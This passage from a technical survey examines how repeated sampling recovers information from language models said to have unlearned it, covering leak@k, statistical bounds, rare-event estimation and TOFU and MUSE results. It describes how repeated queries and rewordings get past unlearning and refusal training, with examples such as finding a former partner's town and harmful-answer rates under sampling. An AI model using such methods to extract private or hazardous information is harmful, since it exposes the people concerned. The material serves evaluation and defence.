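Asking a hundred times makes a rare answer more likely to appear at least once, but it doesn't help the user choose that answer from the rest. If the model answers "Truro" 5% of the time and the user picks one of its answers at random, the chance of picking "Truro" is 5% no matter how many times the user asks.

Hayes and colleagues compare the other answers to an "anonymity set", a group that makes the true answer hard to pick out. This protection disappears when someone can check the answers elsewhere. Their example is a hacker testing credit card numbers. A number obtained on the hundredth attempt is as useful to the hacker as one obtained on the first. The same goes for a phone number or a password, if the system that accepts it allows enough tries. An old medical diagnosis is harder to check, since the only people who know it may be the patient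 and her doctor.

People who want harmful help are often the least able to check whether an answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a hundred times for a dangerous laboratory procedure and gets a hundred different ones, of which one is correct. They might have to carry out a procedure to find out whether it works. Each trial could take weeks, require expensive materials, injure them or attract police attention. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't measure this difficulty, because the evaluator already knows the right answer.

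The usefulness of repeated answers also depends on whether the user can test each step of the procedure separately. Suppose there are five steps, and the model gives ten versions of each, one of them correct. A user who can test each step separately needs at most fifty tests, but one who can test only the finished product may have to try up to 100,000 combinations. A trained chemist or virologist may be able to test individual steps when a beginner can test only the finished product, so the same answers are more useful to the expert.

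*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* holds that suppression is enough for copyrighted text under standard conditions, but that only true removal is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. The much greater harm from a weapon supports the stricter standard. But this ranking of threats needs qualifying, because a person seeking a procedure may gain less from each extra attempt than a publisher looking for its own article. A developer who considers only access and the severity of the harm will miss this difference.

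### Agreement as a substitute for a check

One reply is that a user doesn't need an outside check, because they can compare the answers with each other. An account is more likely to be true if several independent witnesses give it, and perhaps the same holds for repeated answers from a model.

A model's wrong answers often agree with each other, because they all come from the same weights. In the Truro example, London has a probability of 50%, so the more answers someone collects, the more certain London is to win a vote. Training a model to give one particular wrong answer would make its answers agree on it even more. Stroebl and colleagues list other limits researchers have found in majority voting. It can lower accuracy on hard questions, needs many samples when there are many possible answers, and is difficult to use when answers aren't short and discrete. For example, two laboratory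 procedures may be almost identical but differ in a crucial temperature.

Voting works better when unlearning has spread the wrong answers widely. If Truro still has a 5% chance and the rest is spread evenly over 95 other towns, Truro would appear about 20 times in 400 answers and each other town about four times. Greedy decoding would also produce Truro, so a developer could have caught the leak with one question. Greedy decoding might miss it when answers are longer, because the model could state the fact in thirty wordings, none of which is its most likely answer. A user who counted towns instead of sentences would still find that Truro was the most common.

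A user can also make a rough version of Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison by asking the same question about similar people. If Truro comes up far more often for this woman than for the others, it stands out even though London is the most common answer. A single short fact may therefore be poorly protected even when nobody can check it directly. A suitable comparison for a long procedure would be much harder to find.

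### Partial expertise

The other reply is that people who want dangerous information usually know something about the subject, and can throw out the worst answers. How much this helps depends on how many wrong answers get past them. Let q be the chance that a single answer is right, and f the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. If the user always accepts right answers, then

share of accepted answers that are right = q / (q + f × (1 − q)).

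If q is 1% and a user rejects 90% of wrong answers, about 9% of the answers they accept are right. That is nine times better than with no expertise, but they still accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Asking a thousand times instead of a hundred gives them ten times as many of both. If a user rejects 99.9% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers they accept are right.

Stroebl and colleagues studied the same limit in programming, where automatic tests can check an answer but may miss errors. They generated 200 answers to each problem in a standard collection, accepted those that passed its ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong answers that passed the ordinary tests. Some of them could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

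More attempts could even lower a model's score. The experimenters gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a faulty one that passed the ordinary tests. When they subtracted four points, all four models in the main comparison scored best by stopping after at most five attempts, and with a large enough penalty they scored best by not starting. Models tend to solve the easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong.

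These results concern short programs, so they don't establish a five-attempt limit for chemistry or biology. The best number of attempts also varied considerably between models. The formula still applies, because a user who can't tell certain wrong answers from right ones won't learn to do so by collecting more answers. But a determined person can look up the doubtful step in a textbook, ask someone who knows, or test a harmless part of the procedure. The lack of an outside check therefore makes repeated querying less useful to beginners, but it is a poor reason to leave a model able to give a competent expert the missing piece.

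### Automated agents

An automated agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. An agent works for somebody, so it can belong to any of the other groups. Unlike a person, it doesn't get bored. It can reword a question after each failure, and trying again requires only more computation.

Agents may also be able to check answers in ways their users can't. An agent with a browser might compare a leaked address with a public directory, and one that can run code can immediately test whether a program works. This makes repeated attempts more useful for facts that can be verified online and for software, including software that attacks other systems. It makes less difference for laboratory procedures, unless the agent can also order an experiment.

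An agent may request hundreds of answers from a model without anyone wanting protected information. Generating programs until one passes the tests is a common way to get better results. Suppose a company's coding agent does this, and the 150th attempt reproduces a function that the model memorised from somebody else's licensed code. The function passes, and the agent adds it to the company's product. The tests check only that the code works, so the company may not find out about the copying until the code's owner recognises it.

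## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of attempts

The man who asks a model twenty times where his former partner lives has a 64% chance of getting the right town at least once, even though each answer has only a 5% chance of naming it. If a single answer leaks with probability q, it fails to leak with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so

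chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For Truro this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To find how many attempts a user needs for a chosen chance of success P, rearrange the formula:

k ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q).

| Chance that one answer leaks (q) | Average attempts up to the first leak | For a 50% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 6.2 | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 | 90 |
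| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If each attempt has a chance q of producing a leak, a user needs 1/q attempts on average to get one. This is higher than the number needed for an even chance because a few unlucky users need a great many attempts. When q is small, an even chance takes about 0.7/q attempts and a 95% chance about 3/q. Cutting q to a tenth therefore means the user needs about ten times as many attempts. That may be enough to stop someone pressing a button in a chat window, but a program can easily make the extra attempts.

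### A passage that greedy decoding misses

The first row of the table is for the passage from Hayes and colleagues that Pythia 12B failed to reproduce under greedy decoding. The true token ranked second at one position in the continuation and first at every other, so only that one token prevented an exact copy.

The 16.2% rate applies when the decoder samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, at temperature 1. At that rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65% after six attempts, 94% after sixteen, and just over 95% after seventeen.

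The true continuation was also more probable as a whole than the one greedy decoding produced. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of what follows. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 60% and the true one 40%. After the wrong token, the probability is spread over many endings, and the best one has only 10%. After the true token, the memorised ending has a probability of 50%. The greedy text then has a probability of 6%, and the memorised text 20%.

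Hayes and colleagues turn the formula into a definition of extraction. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if, given its opening, n independent attempts have at least a chance p of producing the exact continuation at least once. With k for the user's attempts and P for the chosen chance, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ ≥ P.

The example passage meets the new definition for 17 attempts and a 95% chance, or for 4 attempts and a 50% chance, but not for 3 attempts and a 50% chance. The usual greedy test is the special case of one attempt and certain success. The new definition takes no more computation to apply, because one pass through the model gives q for an exact continuation. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the definition to models that fill in masked tokens in a varying order. The probability of a passage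 then depends on the order, so they average it over several trials.

For an evaluator, the choice of k and P matters a great deal. Hayes and colleagues measured 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited attempts the share would be 9.04%, nearly seven times as high. (It presumably stops there because the sampler considers only 40 tokens at each step, so it can never produce a passage that needs any other.)

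Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose the true token ranks first at all 50 positions, with a probability of 95% each time. Greedy decoding always produces the passage, but a user who samples gets it only about once in 13 attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages that users would have an even chance of extracting reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts, or more than 169 if the standard is a 99.9% chance. Greedy decoding can rank models wrongly too. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model of similar size trained on the same data, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo for every number of attempts tested.

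With enough attempts, a model may also produce text it wasn't trained on. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 spam emails from outside the training data. They found that 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. This is a looser control than the matched comparison described earlier, because spam may be harder to predict than office correspondence, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by predictability alone.

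### How leak@k scores a set of answers

An exact continuation either matches or doesn't. Answers to questions can be partly right, and many different wordings can reveal the same fact. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore give every answer a score S from 0, for no leak, to 1, for a full leak. They define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the most revealing of k independent answers. If the score is always 0 or 1, this is the same as 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ for a single question. For a whole forget set, the evaluator averages leak@k over the questions.

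The obvious way to estimate leak@64 is to draw 64 answers and record the highest score. That estimate is correct on average, but for a yes-or-no score it can only come out as 0 or 1, so it is very noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and average the highest score over every possible set of k answers from among them. If c of the n answers leak, the average is

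1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose 4 answers out of 200 leak. A random set of 64 leaves out 136 of the 200. The chance that all four leaks are among those left out is

(136/200) × (135/199) × (134/198) × (133/197) ≈ 0.21,

so the estimate of leak@64 is 0.79. A simpler method would set q to 4/200, or 2%, and put it into the first formula, giving 0.73. That method gives too low a figure on average, because the formula's curve flattens as q rises. An estimate of q that is too high therefore adds less to the result than an equally large error in the other direction takes away.

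Partial scores work the same way. If three answers score 0, 0.2 and 0.9, the possible pairs have highest scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.67. For larger samples, the evaluator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, sets s₀ to 0, and calculates

Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)), summed over j from 1 to n.

The estimate is right on average but can be imprecise for a single question. Four leaks in 200 answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any q between about 0.55% and 5%, so the true chance of a leak over 64 attempts could be anywhere from 30% to 96%. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise, but a person who wants to know about her own address has only one question.

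Taking the highest of many scores also picks out the scorer's mistakes. If an automatic judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a leak, it will report a leak in 12% of sets of 128 harmless answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid scoring by word overlap on TOFU, partly because the reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words are secret. An answer can copy the rest of the sentence, get the secret wrong and still score highly. They instead use a model that judges whether the answer implies the correct one. A lucky guess still counts as a leak under either method, so even a retrained model's leak@k rises with k.

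### Why averages mislead

Two models that leak equally often on a single attempt can have leaked on very different shares of questions after a hundred attempts at each. The table shows the share of questions that have leaked at least once for three imaginary models, each of which leaks in 1% of answers overall.

| Model | 1 attempt per question | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
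| Every question leaks 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One question in ten leaks 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One question in a hundred always leaks, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that asks each question once can't distinguish these models. For a given average risk, the share of questions that leak grows fastest with repeated attempts when every question has the same risk. But the one person whose address the third model always gives out would be much better off with the first, and the average doesn't show her risk. An evaluator can distinguish the three models by asking each question many times and reporting the results for each question separately.

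Real forget sets contain a mixture. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain what happens to the average in such cases. Two groups had found in 2024 that when models make repeated attempts at many tasks, the average success rate follows

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ,

with a and b constant for a given model and set of tasks. One group studied mathematical problems and the other attempts to get past safeguards. When success is nearly complete, the left side is approximately the share of tasks still unsolved. That share falls as a power of k, which is much slower than the exponential fall of (1 − q)ᵏ. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the tasks one by one, each followed the exponential formula.

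Both are true because the easy questions leak early. After k attempts, most questions with q well above 1/k have leaked, and most with q well below 1/k have not. The share still to leak is therefore roughly the share of questions with q below 1/k. Take the simplest mixture, in which q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance of no leak is then

∫₀¹ (1 − q)ᵏ dq = 1 / (k + 1).

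After 9 attempts, a tenth of the questions have not produced a leak, and after 99 attempts, a hundredth have not. If q were 50% for every question, which would give the same average, only about one in 500 would not have produced a leak after 9 attempts.

More generally, if the share of questions with q below some small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the share that has not leaked after k attempts falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires a mixture of this kind near q = 0. Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits this explanation. It complied with all 159 harmful prompts within the permitted attempts, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law.

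Those resistant questions are the hardest to measure. If an evaluator draws 200 answers, a question with a q of one in 10,000 will nearly always look the same as one that never leaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting one distribution to all the questions, including the number with no successes as a data point, and using it to predict the results at larger k. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average success rates.

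Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a similar curve to unlearned models:

leak@k ≈ 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ).

Here γ corresponds to b, and leakage grows slowly when γ is small. For a TOFU model unlearned with NPO, leak@1 is 0.206 and γ is 0.223. If every question had the same q of 20.6%, leak@16 would be 0.97 and leak@128 would be practically 1. The measured leak@128 is 0.745, and the fitted curve gives 0.73.

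The curve fits LoUK, another unlearning method, less well. LoUK's leak@1 is 0.049 and its γ is 0.141, which predicts a leak@128 of 0.52. The measured value is 0.602, which the curve wouldn't reach until about 480 attempts. At 8 attempts the curve instead overestimates the leakage, predicting 0.29 when the measured value is 0.204. LoUK seems to leave many questions with a small q that start to leak only after dozens of attempts. A developer who used γ to predict the leakage at 1,000 attempts would probably underestimate it, so it is safer to publish the measured values and state how many attempts they cover.

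### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator asks a question 200 times and sees no leak. The best single estimate of q, the chance that any one answer leaks the information, is then zero. But if q were 1%, 200 answers would still contain no leak 13% of the time.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a standard statistical limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to say how large q could still be. With no leaks in n answers, the 95% bound is the q at which such a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

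(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 answers this is 1.49%. (A handy approximation is 3/n.) A user who makes k attempts could then have a leak chance of up to

1 − 0.05^(k/n),

which for 128 attempts is 85%. The test doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 85%, and q may really be zero. But a developer who claims on the strength of this test alone that the deletion holds against 128 attempts has not ruled out a model that usually leaks within that number.

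If the user makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the bound on the chance of a leak is 95%, however large the test. To lower the bound to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many clean answers as the user makes attempts. For 128 attempts, that is 7,476 clean answers to a single question. Lowering the bound to 1% for the same number of attempts takes about 38,000.

When the test finds leaks, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters L + 1 and n − L, where L is the number of leaks. One leak in 200 answers raises the bound on q from 1.5% to 2.35%, and the bound on the chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts from 85% to 95%.

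Graded scores need a larger sample than yes-or-no results to give an equally tight bound. Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer scores above any chosen level by adding √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed share of answers above that level, where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted risk of error. With 200 answers and an α of 5%, that adds 8.7 percentage points, so the bound is 8.7% even if no answer scores above the level, compared with 1.5% for a yes-or-no test. The bound is looser because it holds for every level at once. An evaluator who decides before the test what score counts as a leak can treat the result as yes or no and use the tighter bound.

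When an evaluator tests many questions, the 95% confidence applies to each question separately, not to the whole list. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions. If each had a q of 1.5%, about twenty would still show no leak in 200 answers. To have 95% confidence in all 400 bounds together, the evaluator can divide the 5% risk of error by 400, which raises the bound for a question with no leaks to 4.4%.

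### When attempts are not independent, or the question changes

All these formulas assume that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same q. A service that stores its first answer and returns it to everyone who asks the same question makes a hundred attempts worth no more than one. If a user asks again within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers, which may lead it to repeat them or to try something different. An operator might also change the model or its filters between attempts. The formula for attempts with different probabilities is

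1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_k),

provided that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next.

Rewording the question matters more, because each question has its own q, even when several ask about the same fact. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording isn't meant to get past safeguards.

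Suppose a question about the woman in Truro has a q of 0.1%. Asking it 128 times gives a 12% chance of a leak. If one in twenty rewordings has a q of 10% and the rest stay at 0.1%, a user who picks a wording at random each time has a 53% chance of a leak in 128 attempts. A user who learns from failed attempts can do better, for example by building on a wording that produced the answer "Cornwall". If that wording has a q of 10%, asking it 22 times gives a 90% chance of a leak.

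A clean test of one wording therefore proves nothing about the others. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply only to fixed inputs. An evaluator can partly address this by drawing a random rewording for each of the 200 answers. The 1.5% bound then applies to the average over rewordings, which covers a user who picks wordings in the same random way but not one who searches for the best wording. The searching user's later questions depend on earlier answers, so a formula based on a fixed q can't be used to predict how well the search will work.

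### Measuring leaks too rare to see

When thousands of different answers would reveal the same information, one pass through the model no longer gives q, so the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling answers. If q is one in 10,000, an estimate with a typical error of 10% of q takes about a million answers.

Angell and colleagues show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers, and its errors could account for some of the increase in every model. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests even if the model gave no harmful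 answers. The judge can hardly have erred that often on Olmo's answers, since it marked only 17.9% of the requests.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model leaks. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that leaks more often, samples answers from it, and weights each leaked answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the original leaks once in 10,000 answers, and the copy makes every leaking answer a thousand times more likely, so that it leaks once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy will leak. Each counts as a thousandth of a leak, so the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues made their copies by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers.

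The method can fail badly if the copy leaks the information differently from the original. If the copy nearly always outputs "She lives in Truro", while the original usually reveals the city by describing its cathedral, most samples will miss the original's most common kind of leak. The estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator may see no sign of the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deal with this by training the copy to produce the rare event while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, they needed only 128 answers per estimate after training the copy. On average, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of about 16 of its true probability.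 That is useful when the event would otherwise not be seen at all, but GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and they chose events whose true probability they could check independently.

Other methods avoid building a copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling from the original model and repeatedly moving the remaining effort to unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Such methods are hard to compare because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has an absolute error of only one in a million but is too low by an infinite factor. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more heavily.

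### Forecasting leaks across a whole service

If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of leaking, the service will average one leak a day, and the chance of at least one leak on a given day is 63%. These two figures are close only when the expected number of leaks is well below one, though Angell and colleagues treat them as roughly the same.

In practice, q differs between queries, and a few unusual ones may carry most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest q among a large number of queries from a much smaller test:

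1. Measure q for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Plot −log(−log q) for these ten against the logarithm of how many queries it takes, on average, to meet a value that high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the highest q is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest q will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no leak would have had little reason to expect probabilities that high.

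Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with up to 100,000 computer-generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the transformed probabilities followed a bell curve.

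They also used the product formula for attempts with different probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one leak across all the queries, which could be high even when no single query had a high q. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular sentence because that takes a single pass, although many other sentences could reveal the same instructions. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The highest values often, but not always, followed the expected line.

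A forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions in deployment as in the test and won't adapt them to the model's answers, though a determined user would. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. To forecast from 1,000 test queries to the billions that a popular service handles, a developer would have to extend the line by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

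## What repeated sampling recovers from models said to have forgotten

Greedy decoding can make a failed deletion look successful. Repeated sampling can make a successful deletion look like a failure, because a model that never saw a fact will sometimes guess it. Experiments on unlearned models show both effects, which are often hard to tell apart.

### Harry Potter, 1,024 answers at a time

Scholten and colleagues ran what they call the first formal evaluation of this kind. They took the 2023 Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter and drew 1,024 answers to each question about the books, with top-p at 0.9. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The unlearning seemed to have worked under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions, the 99% upper bound on the chance that a single sampled answer leaks was above 10%.

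Bounds that high reflect actual leaks as well as statistical caution. With no leaks in 1,024 answers, the bound would be 0.45%, and it exceeds 10% only if at least about 80 answers contain the keyword. So for more than a third of the questions, the model gave the keyword in roughly 8% or more of its answers. At a rate of 8%, someone who asks twenty times has about an 81% chance of seeing the keyword at least once.

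The source of the keywords is less clear. The evaluation had no retrained model for comparison, and the web has a lot of material about Harry Potter. When a question asks for somebody's hair colour, a model will also give the right keyword fairly often without knowing the book. Scholten and colleagues claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned information from such models, but the 38% figure does not support so strong a claim.

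They also compared unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors, using the small model Phi-1.5. Methods with the same greedy score on a question could have very different spreads of scores over 1,024 sampled answers. To narrow the spread, they add a term to the unlearning loss that penalises uncertainty about the next token on forget-set questions, and set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeds 90%. Repeated queries reveal little more than the first if the model nearly always gives the same answer, but if that answer contains the information meant to be removed, nearly everyone who asks will get it.

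### TOFU, 200 answers to every question

Reisizadeh and colleagues made a broader comparison that included a retrained model. They used TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors, and drew 200 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. The automatic scorer marked each answer right or wrong, so leak@128 is the expected share of questions that get at least one right answer in 128 attempts. The table gives the results with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

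| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Average score on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with the entropy term | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
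| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two linked optimisation problems. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, adding the entropy term proposed by Scholten and colleagues made NPO leak slightly more. They used a different model and a learning rate ten times lower than Scholten and colleagues did, so the result doesn't decisively refute the proposal.

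On one attempt LoUK leaks less than a quarter as often as NPO, but after 128 attempts it has lost much of that advantage.

Averages over single answers can also hide leaks that repeated sampling would find. With NPO, the 81% of questions that didn't leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers. The other 19% leaked in only 62.4% of sampled answers. These two changes nearly cancel out, so the overall leak rate was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling. A developer who compared only those averages would conclude that greedy decoding was a fair test, although many of the questions that passed it would leak to someone who kept asking.

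The scores are fairly precise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation of leak@128 was less than 0.01. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers and saw much the same pattern, but neither check can distinguish answers the model remembered from lucky guesses.

### How often a model guesses right

The retrained model answered 62.2% of the 400 questions correctly within 128 attempts. Its training data didn't include the twenty authors, so the correct answers can't have come from retained information about them.

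Many TOFU questions are easy to guess in 128 tries, because an author is likely to write in one of a few genres and a question about an author's gender has few likely answers. The retrained model had also trained on the other 180 authors, from which it could learn what kinds of facts GPT-4 tends to invent. Feng and colleagues found that training on some of TOFU's authors improves multiple-choice answers about others. Some of the 62.2% may also be scoring errors.

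At the other end of the comparison, the original model trained on the correct answers, yet a single answer from it passed the scorer only 28.8% of the time. Perhaps the model was too small to learn the facts well, or the scorer required every detail in a long reference sentence. Either way, training on the authors raises the success rate by only 0.119 on one attempt and 0.264 on 128. NPO reverses 69% of that increase on one attempt but only 53% on 128. By this measure, NPO removes or suppresses something, but it works less well when the user keeps asking. This is a more modest finding than the raw 0.745 suggests.

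Subtracting the retrained model's score from NPO's also doesn't show how many facts NPO kept. NPO answered about 298 questions correctly and the retrained model about 249, but the difference of 49 is a net figure. NPO may, for example, have kept the facts behind a hundred questions and lost the ability to guess at fifty others. An evaluator would have to compare the two models question by question to find out.

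One question in the paper asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date in 1930, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model's most revealing answer out of 128 named Amos Golan, while NPO, with top-p at 1, produced the right name. Moshe Ben-David isn't a very unusual name, so luck is possible, but the contrast is some evidence that NPO had kept it. BLUR-NPO produced Yossi Ben-David, which counts as no leak even though the surname is right.

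Another question was about the field in which Ji-Yeon Park, an invented author, writes. BLUR-NPO gave the right answer, leadership, within 128 attempts, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology. BLUR-NPO may therefore still hold facts that the retrained model doesn't, even though its average is lower. A good average doesn't show that any particular person's information is gone.

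### A new number for bus route 666

The guessing problem is even clearer on MUSE's news articles. One article reported that a Polish bus company would renumber its route 666 to Hel. Under greedy decoding, the original model gave the new number, 669, while three unlearned models and the retrained model produced irrelevant text. In 64 sampled answers, all five models gave 669 at least once.

The retrained model never trained on the article but also produced 669, so counting that number as a leak from the unlearned models means counting it as a leak from the retrained model too. It may have guessed, since a bus company is likely to pick a nearby number, or it may have seen the story elsewhere. Reisizadeh and colleagues give two more examples from the news articles, about a theft of 100 gigabytes of data and a plan to cut 11,000 jobs. The retrained model also produced both of these numbers within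 128 answers.

The table shows their overall results for Llama-2-7B on 100 questions about the articles.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Average score on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Gradient difference | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE with NPO | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

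These figures look worse than TOFU's, but the scoring is more lenient. It measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so "50 gigabytes" would get half credit when the correct answer is "100 gigabytes".

The paper's table omits the retrained model, which appears only in the heatmaps. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a retrained model scores 0.324 on the standard version of this test, with one answer per question. That figure isn't directly comparable with the leak@1 scores, because sampling at a temperature of 1 lowers them. The original model's leak@1 score is 0.38, but it scores about 0.64 in the MUSE paper's own test. Still, a retrained model that scores 0.324 on one answer would presumably score a good deal higher on its best of 128, so some of NPO's 0.94 must come from guessing.

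Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked at how a leak develops within an answer. An article gave the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland as £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only about 18%, but by the end of the price the correct digits had a probability of about 86%. Once a model produces one improbable token, the rest of a memorised answer can therefore follow. This example is weak evidence, since the figures are averages over two leaking answers, and almost any model would follow "£45.5" with a zero. If only two of the 500 answers they sampled leaked, someone who asked 128 times would still have a 40% chance of getting the price.

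### Why top-p matters more than temperature

Whether repeated attempts recover anything new depends heavily on the decoding settings. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more attempts at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it rose clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. On the news articles, temperature and top-p both had an effect, but top-p's was again larger.

In the Truro example with top-p at 0.2, London's 50% probability exceeds the limit by itself, so sampling works like greedy decoding and every answer is London, however many times the user asks. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers London's probability to 37.7%, which is still enough to exclude the other towns.

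A low temperature makes unlikely answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. At a temperature of 0.2, Truro's 5% would shrink to about one in 100,000, so most users would almost never see it. But if the top token has 40% and the true one 35%, the true one still comes up about a third of the time. The leaks at low temperature are therefore probably cases where the true answer was almost as likely as the top one, so the model only narrowly passed the greedy test.

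Scores on retained material barely changed across the settings, so an operator could lower top-p with little loss of performance there. This would suppress leaks only for users who can't change the setting themselves. A leak rate is also hard to interpret without the settings used to measure it. The Harry Potter results used a top-p of 0.9, which discards improbable tokens that the tests at a top-p of 1 allow.

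### Training on the model's own leaks

Most unlearning methods use a fixed forget set, which may leave out other wordings of the same fact. RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, looks for those other wordings in the model's own answers. On TOFU it works like this:

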